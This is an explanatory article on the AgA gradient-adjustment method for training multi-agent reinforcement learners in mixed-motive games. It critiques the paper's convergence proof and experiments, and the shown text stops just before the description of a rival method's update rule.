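# Yali Du and colleagues on aligning individual and collective objectives in multi-agent cooperation

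## The problem: agents whose own rewards conflict with the group's

*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* is a machine-learning paper by Yang Li, Wenhao Zhang and five co-authors, including Yali Du. It proposes altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), a rule for training several artificial agents together when what benefits one agent partly conflicts with what is good for the group. Each training step starts from the direction that helps the group and adds a correction that includes the agents' own interests. The team posted the paper in February 2024, and it appeared later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Du is the fifth of the seven authors and not a corresponding author. Her King's College London staff page, *Dr Yali Du*, lists her as a Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence and head of the Distributed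 AI Research Group.

### How agents learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts, then the state changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called a policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to maximise long-run reward, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*.

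Researchers often describe training in terms of a loss, a quantity that training is meant to reduce. In the simplest case the loss is the reward with its sign reversed, so an agent earning 1.5 has a loss of −1.5. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry measures how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed, and together the entries give the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats. In symbols, each step is w ← w − η∇ℓ(w), where w stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. Because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current parameters, descent can settle at a nearby low point when a much lower one lies elsewhere.

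Each agent has its own loss, which depends on every agent's parameters, but each agent can update only its own parameters. As an agent updates them to reduce its loss, the other agents' updates change the gradient it is following. This is one reason why methods that work for a single learner can fail for a group.

### Pure and mixed motives

How badly they fail depends on how the agents' interests relate. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) use the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between pure-motive and mixed-motive interactions. In a pure-motive interaction, the players' incentives either coincide completely, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi, or conflict completely, as in Go. In a mixed-motive interaction, they partly coincide and partly conflict.

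Du and colleagues explain the difference with football. Players who care only about winning will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also earns a bonus for goals they score personally, the game becomes mixed-motive, since a player may now shoot when a pass would have been better. The bonus is still roughly in line with the team's interests. But if the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player's best move damages the team. The game is then a social dilemma, which is a mixed-motive game where everyone does worse if each player pursues their own advantage.

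Mixed motives are the usual case. They occur in 80.6% of the games in one taxonomy of two-player games, according to *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026). But standard test environments have concentrated on full cooperation and strict competition. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is meant to fill this gap. Its examples of mixed motives include supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions.

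### A two-player public goods game

The smallest example that Li and colleagues use is a public goods game. Two players each hold a budget of 1. Player i puts an amount aᵢ, anywhere between 0 and 1, into a common pool and keeps the rest. The host of the game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it evenly, whoever paid in. Each player therefore gets back 0.75 for every unit in the pool, and the payoff is

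pᵢ = 1 − aᵢ + 0.75(a₁ + a₂).

Social welfare is the sum of the two payoffs. At the extremes the game gives these results, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 gives 1 | Player 2 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives 1** | 1.5 and 1.5 (welfare 3) | 0.75 and 1.75 (welfare 2.5) |
| **Player 1 gives 0** | 1.75 and 0.75 (welfare 2.5) | 1 and 1 (welfare 2) |

Both players prefer the top left cell to the bottom right, so their interests partly align. But each player earns 0.25 more by giving nothing, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own, is therefore for both to give nothing. Game theorists distinguish two motives for not giving in such games, and both are present here. Greed is the temptation to exploit a partner who gives (1.75 against 1.5), and fear is the wish not to be the only giver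 (1 against 0.75).

The same conflict appears in the gradients. Let each player's single parameter be its contribution. If player 1 contributes one more unit, it gives up that unit and gets back 0.75, so its payoff changes by −0.25 and its loss by +0.25. The individual gradient ξ collects each agent's effect on its own loss, so here it is (0.25, 0.25). Gradient descent moves against ξ and lowers both contributions.

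The collective loss here is the negative of social welfare, which is the sum of the two payoffs, 2 + 0.5(a₁ + a₂). Every extra unit that either player contributes therefore raises welfare by 0.5. The collective gradient, written ξ_c, is (−0.5, −0.5), and descent along it raises both contributions. Unlike the individual gradient, it includes the 0.75 that each contributed unit brings to the other player.

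Suppose both players start by giving 0.5, which earns them 1.25 each, and train with a step size of 0.1. If they follow their individual gradients, each cuts its contribution by 0.025 per step and reaches zero after twenty steps. If they follow the collective gradient instead, each adds 0.05 per step and reaches its whole budget after ten steps.

### Two plain training rules and what is wrong with them

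Li and colleagues compare AgA with two baselines, Simul-Ind and Simul-Co. In both, all agents update at the same time. Each agent follows its individual gradient in Simul-Ind and the collective gradient in Simul-Co.

Du and colleagues object that Simul-Ind misses the group optimum, and the public goods game supports their objection. In that game, perfectly competent learners end with a welfare of 2 when 3 was available. More training would not help, because the agents have already found their best replies to each other.

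The case against Simul-Co is less obvious, since in this game it leads both players to the best joint result and leaves each better off than mutual refusal would. Li and colleagues object that it can neglect individuals. A change that gives one agent 3 and takes 1 from another raises the total by 2, so the collective gradient points towards it however little the second agent already has. They illustrate this with a toy game with curved reward functions, in which Simul-Co climbs towards a high total without regard to player 1's interests.

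Part of this objection is about using total reward as the measure of the group's good. Du and colleagues point out that there are other measures, such as the reward of the worst-off agent, and that a designer can track inequality alongside the sum. Including fairness in the collective loss would give individuals more protection under Simul-Co, though someone would have to decide how much fairness counts.

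When all agents receive the same reward, it is also hard to tell whether any one agent's actions earned it, and some agents may learn to do little while others do the work. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, cite it as the reason why simply optimizing the group's reward is ineffective.

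### Earlier remedies: changing the reward

Before AgA, researchers had mostly looked for something between the two baselines by altering what each agent receives. The most direct way is to share rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally. In the public goods game, this makes the value of contributing one more unit −0.25 + α, so any α above 0.25 turns a free-rider into a contributor. The threshold depends on the multiplier, so a designer who does not know the payoffs cannot calculate it.

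Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, had the agents learn the mixture. Each agent starts with only its own loss and gradually adjusts how that loss is divided among the group, while the total stays the same. Agents guide these adjustments by the price of anarchy, the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so they derived an upper bound on a local version, which agents can estimate as they train.

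Other remedies address how rewards are distributed. Hughes and colleagues built on a model from behavioural economics in which an agent receives one penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more, roughly corresponding to envy and guilt. They tested it in sequential social dilemmas, games played over many steps in which selfish acts bring immediate rewards but harm the group later. In a search over possible weights, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt gave the strongest results. Such weights do not carry over from game to game. In the one-shot public goods game, for example, a guilt weight of 0.05 is too small to offset the 0.25 that a player gains by holding back a unit.

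Social value orientation (SVO), which McKee and colleagues adapted from social psychology, generalizes the idea. It represents the split between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others as an angle, θ = arctan(others' average ÷ own reward), and assigns the agent a target angle. A target of 0° makes the agent selfish, 45° makes it seek equal rewards, and 90° makes it purely altruistic. The agent trains on its own reward minus a weight times the difference between the actual and target angles. Since the angle ignores the size of the rewards, it is 45° both when two players give everything and when they give nothing. For an agent with that target, only the own-reward term favors the outcome with higher rewards.

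McKee and colleagues' experiments also show that a group can earn a high total reward while some of its members get little. In an apple-gathering game where overharvested patches never regrow, populations of only altruists earned an average total reward of 1,552.7, compared with 587.6 for selfish populations. But a few of the altruists received most of the reward.

Gifting leaves agents selfish but lets them give part of their reward to someone else. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced it in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, preferred it to reward sharing, which assumes that somebody can force the agents to care about each other. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best together but a lone hunter fares badly, so cautious learners often settle for foraging. Gifts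 early in training reduce the risk of hunting and make the better equilibrium easier to reach. Wang and colleagues also proved that in one-shot games gifting creates no new equilibria in which players choose fixed actions, since keeping a gift always yields more reward than giving it. Gifting can therefore steer agents towards a good equilibrium that already exists, but the one-shot public goods game has no such equilibrium.

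Li and colleagues object that this line of work often takes effort in manual design and often lacks theoretical grounding, by which they mainly mean an account of where the learning process will end up. The first criticism fits well, since Hughes and colleagues searched for their envy and guilt weights, and McKee and colleagues ran a search for each of their two games and settled on different weights, 0.2 and 0.1. Reward design has remained difficult since AgA was published. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) proposes another modified reward and still treats reward design as hard even for a single agent.

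The complaint about theory is fair for only some of the remedies. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player Stag Hunts, if even one agent is sufficiently prosocial, learning from uncertain starting beliefs leads only to joint hunting. Wang and colleagues analysed gifting as a dynamical system, and D3C is based on a proved bound. But the first two results concern particular simple games, and the D3C bound measures inefficiency near the agents' current position, which does not guarantee that they will converge on a good one. Li and colleagues looked for such a guarantee in the gradients, after the agents compute their losses but before they update.

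## The AgA update and the mathematical argument for it

AgA changes the direction in which the agents' parameters move and leaves their rewards unchanged. To analyse this, Li and colleagues describe training as a differentiable mixed-motive game, which consists of the players, their parameters and their losses, which must be twice-differentiable. They state the mixed-motive condition only in words, and their proof never uses it, so the result would apply equally to a game without conflict.

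### Fixed points

Gradient descent stops at fixed points, where the gradient is zero. Whether a fixed point is a good place to stop depends on the curvature of the loss there, which the Hessian describes. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the point is a local minimum. It is stable, meaning that descent returns to it after a small disturbance. A fixed point where the loss curves downward in every direction is a local maximum and is unstable. At a saddle, the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, and the theory behind AgA does not cover that case.

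The stable fixed points of the collective loss are therefore its local minima, though individual agents may still gain by moving away from them.

When each agent follows the gradient of its own loss, the agents may never reach a fixed point. Suppose player 1 controls x and has the loss xy, while player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. The individual gradient is ξ = (y, −x), which is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). With very small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever. This is the simplest case of an example that *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) uses to motivate its method.

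### Two earlier adjustments

Consensus adjustment, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces ξ with

ξ + λHᵀξ,

where H is the matrix of derivatives of ξ, Hᵀ is its transpose (rows and columns swapped), and λ sets the weight of the added term. Hᵀξ is the gradient of ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of ξ, so descending along it shrinks ξ towards zero. In the circling game Hᵀξ is (x, y), which points straight out from the origin, and descent moves against it, inward to the equilibrium.

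But the gradient is also zero at a maximum. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which both players have the loss −(κ/2)(x² + y²), which is highest at the origin. Ordinary descent correctly moves away from the origin. The consensus update is κ(λκ − 1)(x, y), so when λ is larger than 1/κ, descent leads both players to the origin instead.

Their alternative, symplectic adjustment, splits H into a symmetric part S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(H − Hᵀ). Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, relate S to games where the players in effect descend a single shared function, and A to games with a conserved quantity, like the circling game. The update adds only the rotational part:

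ξ + λAᵀξ.

On the dome, A is zero, so the update is ordinary descent and moves away from the top. A positive λ can still pull players into an unstable point when strong rotation surrounds it, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the sign of λ at each step. The added term Aᵀξ is always perpendicular to ξ, and their proof depends on this.

They also tried a method they call aligned consensus optimization, which keeps the whole term Hᵀξ and chooses its sign according to the curvature. They warn that it behaves strangely when all players share one function, because multiplying by the Hessian exaggerates steep directions relative to shallow ones and so slows convergence. The warning matters for AgA, which applies the same multiplication to the single collective loss.

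### Building the AgA update

Consensus and symplectic adjustment both start from the individual gradient and look for stable points of the individual losses. AgA starts from the collective gradient ξ_c, which alone would give Simul-Co. It then adds the individual gradient ξ, to bring in the agents' own interests, and the curvature term H_cᵀξ_c, which is the consensus term computed for the collective loss. The alignment parameter λ multiplies both additions:

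ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀξ_c).

Since H_c is symmetric, the transpose makes no difference, and g can stand for H_cξ_c from here on. The sign rule uses inner products, written ⟨a, b⟩, which multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results. An inner product is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the individual gradient ξ.
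2. Compute the collective gradient ξ_c.
3. Compute g as the gradient of ½‖ξ_c‖².
4. Give λ the sign of ⟨ξ_c, g⟩ × (⟨ξ, g⟩ + ‖g‖²). The designer has fixed its size in advance.
5. Pass ξ_c + λ(ξ + g) to any gradient descent optimizer.

Step 3 avoids building the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Differentiating ½‖ξ_c‖² gives the product H_cξ_c directly, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Even so, an AgA step took between two and three times as long as an ordinary one in Li and colleagues' measurements.

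The sign of λ in step 4 depends on two factors. The first, ⟨ξ_c, g⟩, measures the curvature of the collective loss along ξ_c, so it is positive in a bowl and negative on a dome. The sign of the second, ⟨ξ + g, g⟩, depends on whether the adjustment points with g or against it. In a bowl, λ is positive when the adjustment points with g and negative when it points against g. On a dome, the signs are reversed.

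All agents share the same λ, and computing it requires every agent's loss. AgA therefore suits centralized training with decentralized execution, in which agents exchange information while learning but later act on their own observations.

### The toy game

In the toy game that Li and colleagues use to criticize Simul-Co, two players each choose a real number. Their losses are

ℓ₁ = −sin(a₁a₂ + a₂²) and ℓ₂ = −[cos(1 + a₁ − (1 + a₂)²) + a₁a₂²].

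From the same starting point, Simul-Ind and both earlier adjustments end at unstable points or local maxima of the collective reward. Simul-Co and AgA continue towards high collective reward. Simul-Co crosses the peaks and troughs of player 1's reward, whereas AgA moves along a ridge of it. The formula suggests that AgA stays on the ridge because of player 1's entry in ξ, −a₂cos(a₁a₂ + a₂²). This entry is zero on a ridge, and with a positive λ it pushes player 1 back after a small drift to either side. AgA's route is slower, and in an earlier version of the paper Li and colleagues counted 100 steps for AgA and 65 for Simul-Co.

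Du and colleagues also ran AgA without the sign rule for 40 steps. The paths with and without the rule separated from the 14th step, and by the end the rule had saved about 15% of the steps.

These are single paths in one game, which is an odd choice for showing convergence. Player 2's reward contains the term a₁a₂², which can grow without limit, while the sine and cosine stay between −1 and 1. The game therefore has no highest collective reward, so the "social optimum" that Li and colleagues describe can only be a high point within the region they plotted.

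### The corollary and the gap in its proof

Corollary 4.3 of the paper states the formal guarantee. If λ follows the sign rule, the angle between the AgA update and g is no larger than the angle between ξ_c and g near a stable fixed point of the collective loss, and no smaller near an unstable one. Li and colleagues describe this as pulling the gradient towards stable points and pushing it away from unstable ones.

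The proof adapts the one for symplectic adjustment. Writing u for the AgA update, the squared cosine of its angle to g is

cos²θ = ⟨u, g⟩² / (‖u‖²‖g‖²).

A larger squared cosine means the two directions lie closer to the same line. The proof determines whether this quantity rises or falls as λ moves away from zero. The numerator changes at the rate 2⟨ξ_c, g⟩(⟨ξ, g⟩ + ‖g‖²), and the sign rule uses the sign of this expression.

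But the denominator contains the length of the update, which also depends on λ:

‖u‖² = ‖ξ_c‖² + 2λ⟨ξ_c, ξ + g⟩ + terms in λ².

Li and colleagues take the sign of the derivative from the numerator alone, as if the length in the denominator were constant. Balduzzi and colleagues do the same in their proof, but they justify the step by showing that their denominator has no term proportional to λ, because Aᵀξ is perpendicular to ξ. Li and colleagues' proof needs a similar property, but AgA's adjustment ξ + g doesn't have one.

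A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that the corollary is false as stated. Let two agents control one parameter each, with

ℓ_c = ½(w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂²),
ℓ₁ = ½ℓ_c + 9.5w₁ + 5w₂,
ℓ₂ = ½ℓ_c − 9.5w₁ − 5w₂.

The individual losses add up to the collective loss, which is a bowl with its minimum at (0, 0). At the point w = (4/3, −2/3), the quantities in the algorithm are:

| Quantity | Value |
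|---|---|
| Collective gradient ξ_c | (1, 0) |
| Curvature term g = H_cξ_c | (1, 0.5) |
| Individual gradient ξ | (10, −5) |
| ⟨ξ_c, g⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨ξ, g⟩ + ‖g‖² | 7.5 + 1.25 = 8.75 |

Both factors in the sign rule are positive, so λ is positive. With λ = 0.1, the update is (1, 0) + 0.1 × (11, −4.5) = (2.1, −0.45). The angle to g grows from 26.6 degrees for the collective gradient to 38.7 degrees for AgA, but under the corollary it should shrink or stay the same.

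The adjustment (11, −4.5) has a large part along ξ_c, which makes the update longer without turning it. Only the perpendicular part, (0, −4.5), can turn it, and that part points away from g. A correct rule for small λ would replace the factor ⟨ξ, g⟩ + ‖g‖² with

⟨ξ + g, g⟩ − ⟨ξ_c, g⟩⟨ξ_c, ξ + g⟩ / ‖ξ_c‖².

In the example this equals 8.75 − 11 = −2.25, so the correct sign is negative. The corollary fails because of the individual gradient, the term that brings in the agents' own interests. If AgA added only g, the corrected factor would be ‖g‖² − ⟨ξ_c, g⟩²/‖ξ_c‖², which is never negative, and the claim about angles would hold for small λ.

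### What the sign rule does achieve

A weaker guarantee survives. The inner product of the AgA update with g is

⟨ξ_c, g⟩ + λ(⟨ξ, g⟩ + ‖g‖²).

The sign rule gives the added part the same sign as ⟨ξ_c, g⟩. AgA therefore raises this inner product near a stable point and lowers it near an unstable one, or leaves it unchanged, whatever the size of λ.

The result is useful because g is the gradient of ½‖ξ_c‖², so a small enough step of size η changes that quantity by about −η times the inner product. At the same step size, AgA therefore shrinks the collective gradient at least as fast as Simul-Co near a stable point and enlarges it at least as fast near an unstable one. In the example, the inner product is 1.875 for AgA and 1 for Simul-Co. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) repeats the description of AgA as pulling agents towards stable points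 and pushing them away from unstable ones, and the description is right in this sense.

Part of AgA's advantage comes from taking a longer step. Per unit of distance moved, the figures in the example are 0.87 for AgA and 1 for Simul-Co. A longer step helps little with optimizers such as Adam, which Li and colleagues suggest using. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so an update that is always twice as long produces hardly any extra movement.

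The angle to g is also a doubtful measure of progress. In the example, the line from the minimum to the current point runs in the direction (4/3, −2/3). The collective gradient is 26.6 degrees from that line, and the AgA update is 14.5 degrees from it. So at this point AgA fails the corollary's test but heads more directly for the group optimum than Simul-Co does. This happens because multiplying by the Hessian turns g further towards the steep directions and away from the direct route, a distortion that Balduzzi and colleagues warned about.

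### Limits of the guarantee

Even a corrected proof of the angle claim would cover only values of λ close to zero, because it relies on a derivative taken there. Li and colleagues use λ = 100 in their main experiments. At that value, the update in the example is (1101, −450), and the collective gradient ξ_c contributes only (1, 0) of it. Unless ξ_c is much larger than the other terms, it has little effect on the AgA update at λ = 100. Balduzzi and colleagues found that aligned consensus performed poorly without its first term, perhaps because it was attracted to saddles.

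The agents can also fail to settle near a minimum of the collective loss. As they approach it, ξ_c and g shrink to zero, but ξ does so only if each agent's gradient of its own loss is also zero there. In the example, ξ is (9.5, −5) at the minimum. The sign rule makes the update zero at exactly that point, but at almost any point nearby the update is roughly λ(9.5, −5) or its opposite, however close the agents are. With the step size and λ fixed, the agents keep overshooting. They can settle only if one of the two shrinks during training.

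The sign rule can also make AgA work against the agents' individual interests. In a bowl, λ is negative whenever ⟨ξ, g⟩ is below −‖g‖², which happens when descending the individual gradients would sharply increase the size of the collective gradient. AgA then subtracts a multiple of ξ. Suppose the example's individual losses are instead ℓ₁ = ½ℓ_c − 10.5w₁ − 5w₂ and ℓ₂ = ½ℓ_c + 10.5w₁ + 5w₂. The collective loss is the same, but ξ is now (−10, 5) and the rule makes λ negative. With λ = −0.1, the update is (1.9, −0.55). Agent 1's loss initially rises by 16.25 per unit of step size, compared with 10 under Simul-Co, the method that Li and colleagues criticize for neglecting individuals.

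Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their adjustment may make a player act against its own interest, since they only want to find stable points. Li and colleagues cite this as a weakness of earlier gradient methods, but AgA's sign rule doesn't prevent it either. They acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they focus mainly on reaching stable points of the collective objective.

In the public goods game, the effect of AgA can depend on how the sign rule handles zero. If each player's parameter is its contribution, the collective gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) everywhere, so H_c, g and the product in the sign rule are all zero. If the sign of zero is taken to be zero, as is usual, λ is also zero and AgA is identical to Simul-Co. Balduzzi and colleagues add 0.1 inside their sign rule, which makes λ positive in such cases, but Li and colleagues' algorithm omits this term. If the algorithm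 included it, the AgA update would be (−0.5 + 0.25λ) for each player, and any λ above 2 would make both players cut their contributions.

Li and colleagues nevertheless report different results for AgA and Simul-Co in this game. If both methods ran with the same settings, a systematic difference must come from how parameters map to contributions. The paper gives the players parameters w₁ and w₂ and contributions a₁ and a₂, but it doesn't include a formula connecting them. According to its NeurIPS checklist, the main code is in the supplemental material.

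One common choice would be the logistic function, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps contributions between 0 and 1 and gives the collective loss curvature. When both players contribute the same amount, and that amount isn't exactly half, the sign rule always makes λ negative. If λ has size 1, as Li and colleagues set it for this game, the AgA update is then about 1.5 times the collective gradient. With this mapping, AgA would follow the same path as Simul-Co in longer steps, and the extra length would come from subtracting the players' own interests.

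## What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested AgA in the two-player public goods game, in two grid games with five agents each, and in a StarCraft II battle with ten units. These results matter despite the gap in the proof, because a training rule can work well for reasons its designers didn't give.

### The public goods game

Each method trained the two players in 50 separate runs of at most 100 steps. Besides Simul-Ind and Simul-Co, the baselines were consensus adjustment, symplectic adjustment, social value orientation (SVO) and the selfishness-level method (SL), which adds a share of the group's reward to each agent's own. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals for welfare, were:

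| Method | Player 1 | Player 2 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgA | 1.443 | 1.459 | 2.903 ± 0.023 |
| Simul-Co | 1.433 | 1.381 | 2.814 ± 0.033 |
| SL | 1.314 | 1.371 | 2.684 ± 0.049 |
| Simul-Ind | 1.133 | 1.184 | 2.316 ± 0.039 |
| Symplectic adjustment | 1.175 | 1.137 | 2.312 ± 0.044 |
| Consensus adjustment | 1.156 | 1.150 | 2.306 ± 0.039 |
| SVO | 1.104 | 1.060 | 2.164 ± 0.026 |

Welfare in this game is 2 plus the average contribution, so players gave about 90% of their budgets under AgA, 81% under Simul-Co and 32% under Simul-Ind. AgA's lead over Simul-Co is small, but the confidence intervals do not overlap.

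Li and colleagues also call AgA the fairest method because its two players earned nearly the same on average. This is weak evidence because the rules treat both players alike, so their averages over 50 runs can be close even if one player does much better than the other in every run. By this standard, consensus adjustment was even fairer. The equality metric E is more useful because it measures the gap within each run. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. AgA also ranked first on E, by a modest margin, with 0.960 compared with 0.941 for Simul-Co and 0.923 for Simul-Ind. These scores correspond to average gaps of about 0.23, 0.33 and 0.36 between the two payoffs.

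AgA took 1,389 steps and Simul-Co took 3,252. These must be totals over many runs, since no run could exceed 100 steps. If they cover all 50 runs, AgA averaged about 28 steps per run and Simul-Co about 65. But an AgA step took 2.74 times as long as a Simul-Ind step, and Simul-Co finished sooner than AgA, in 910 milliseconds compared with 1,035.

If AgA were following Simul-Co's path in larger steps, one would also expect it to need fewer steps and do slightly better. AgA does follow that path in larger steps when a logistic function turns parameters into contributions. Running Simul-Co with a larger step size would show whether AgA adds anything more in this game.

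### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest are sequential social dilemmas played on a grid. Each of the five agents sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. Agents can also fire a beam, which reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard while waste collects in a river. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing above a certain level of pollution. Some agents have to leave the orchard to clean the river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, agents can pick too many apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes a version in which the chance that an apple regrows depends on how many others remain within a radius of 3, and is zero when none do. An agent that picks quickly gains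 at first, but can leave the group with a patch that never regrows.

Li and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a policy moves in one update. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 20 million steps in Cleanup and 10 million in Harvest. For AgA, they computed an individual and a collective version of PPO's policy loss and combined their gradients. They did not change how they trained the critic, the network that estimates future rewards.

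AgA had the highest welfare in both games. In Cleanup it averaged 105.15, about 56% more than SL, the next best method. In Harvest it averaged 33.55 more than SVO, which came second. With λ = 100, E was 0.959 in Cleanup and 0.982 in Harvest, so the agents' rewards were close to equal.

These averages come from only three random seeds, meaning three training runs that differ in their random choices. The usual 95% interval for the mean extends 4.3 standard errors to each side with three runs, compared with about 2 with 50 runs. A lead of 56% is large, but three runs are too few to estimate well how much it would vary.

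### A fairness term and a shared policy

It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from AgA's update rule, because the methods also differed in other ways. For AgA and consensus adjustment, the collective loss in Cleanup and Harvest was based on

Σᵢ [rᵢ − α(1 − arctan(Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ / rᵢ))],

where rᵢ is agent i's reward and α is a constant. Li and colleagues call this expression the loss, but it rises with reward, so training must reduce its negative. Without the α term it is simply social welfare. The α term favors equality. If five agents earn equal rewards, their arctangents add up to about 6.63, while if one agent takes everything the sum is about 6.28. Li and colleagues describe this term as a way to improve both group performance and fairness. They also put it in the individual rewards of the SVO agents, but they do not mention it for Simul-Co.

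AgA therefore seems to have had a different goal from Simul-Co as well as a different update. Changing the goal can greatly affect results in Cleanup. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents without an AgA-style adjustment. When the agents maximized total reward, consumption leveled off near 40 apples per episode, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. When they maximized the sum of the logarithms of their expected rewards, which gives more weight to gains by agents who have little, consumption reached about 120 apples and was spread much more evenly. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps and their fairness term differed from AgA's, so the effect may not be the same size in the AgA experiments. But a fairer goal could explain some or all of AgA's lead over Simul-Co.

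The comparison with consensus adjustment is more informative, since Li and colleagues gave both methods the same collective loss. AgA did better in both games, which suggests that the individual gradient or the sign rule helped. Training Simul-Co on the fairness-adjusted loss would be a more direct control.

Simul-Ind was also at a disadvantage because it trained a separate policy for each agent, while every other method trained one policy that all five agents used. Each of its policies therefore learned only from one agent's experience instead of the whole group's. Simul-Ind's weaker results may reflect this slower learning as well as selfishness.

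Parameter sharing can also affect fairness. Xu and colleagues used separate networks because agents that share parameters in effect learn a single policy, which presumes that they behave similarly. With sharing, one agent is less likely to do all the cleaning while another does all the harvesting, which may partly explain the high values of E. Sharing also departs from the theory behind AgA, in which each agent controls its own parameters.

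### A StarCraft battle with selfish units

Li and colleagues considered Cleanup and Harvest relatively simple, so they built a larger test called Selfish-MMM2. It modifies MMM2, a map in a widely used set of StarCraft II combat tasks. The agents control seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac against the game's built-in bot. The bot has 11 units according to the main text but 12 according to the list in the appendix.

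In the standard task, all units share one reward. In Selfish-MMM2, each unit is rewarded only for the damage it deals and is penalized if it dies. A unit may therefore earn more by staying out of danger when the team needs it in the fight. This conflict is sharpest for the Medivac, which heals other units and has no weapon. Its reward can never rise above zero, so its only individual incentive is to survive.

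Agents trained with AgA won 92.64% of their battles. Li and colleagues report this as "23.61 percent more" than SL, which again came second. SL therefore won about 69% of the time if they mean percentage points, or about 75% if they mean a relative increase. Simul-Ind again used separate policies and, unlike the other methods, had no centralized critic.

The win rate measures only the group's success. A team can win while some of its units die every time, and the StarCraft results include no measure of how individual units fared. Individual outcomes can be very unequal even when the group does well. In an apple-gathering game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), one agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples under the method with the highest collective return. The StarCraft result is good evidence that AgA can produce effective teams, but it does not show that AgA aligned the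 units' interests with the team's.

### The size of λ and the sign rule

Li and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000 in Cleanup and Harvest, and 100 gave the highest welfare in both. In StarCraft, larger values sped up early progress, and 100 was again the best overall. They used λ = 100 for the comparisons with other methods.

This means they chose λ on the same games they used to judge AgA. With three seeds per setting, the best of several values will tend to look somewhat better than it would in new runs. It would have been fairer to choose λ in one set of runs or games, report results from another, and give the baselines the same amount of tuning.

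Du and colleagues also ran AgA without the sign rule. Without it, welfare in Cleanup and Harvest improved less during the second half of training. In StarCraft, the two versions learned at nearly the same speed early on, but the version with the rule had a higher final win rate.

This is the most direct evidence that the sign rule helps, since the two versions differ only in that rule. The result is consistent with the weaker guarantee but does not resolve the problem with the corollary about angles. The rule also has a large effect at λ = 100, where changing the sign nearly reverses most updates.

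### Differences from the first version

The February 2024 version of the paper reported a smaller advantage for AgA in Cleanup than the final version does. In the earlier version, AgA's welfare peaked at 83.90, about 16% above Simul-Co's 72.02. The final version reports an average of 105.15 for AgA, 56% above SL. Because the earlier figure is a peak and the later one is an average, the change from 83.90 to 105.15 does not by itself show that AgA improved.

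The preferred λ in Harvest also changed, from 0.1 in the first version to 100 in the final one. This suggests that the best value depends heavily on the details of the set-up. Anyone applying AgA to a new problem would probably have to search for λ again, which weakens its advantage over reward methods that need hand-tuned weights.

### An outside test by the designers of a rival method

Few outside researchers have tested AgA. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, compared their method with seven others, including D3C, but not with AgA. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used Cleanup and Harvest but chose baselines that share their fairness objective. Woojun Kim and Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University did test AgA, in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware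 Gradient Adjustment*, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025.

Kim and Sycara argue that AgA concentrates on stability and does not deal directly with conflicts between individual and collective gradients. Their alternative, FCGrad, does. They work with expected rewards instead of losses, so their gradients point uphill and agents move along them. Each agent updates its policy as follows:

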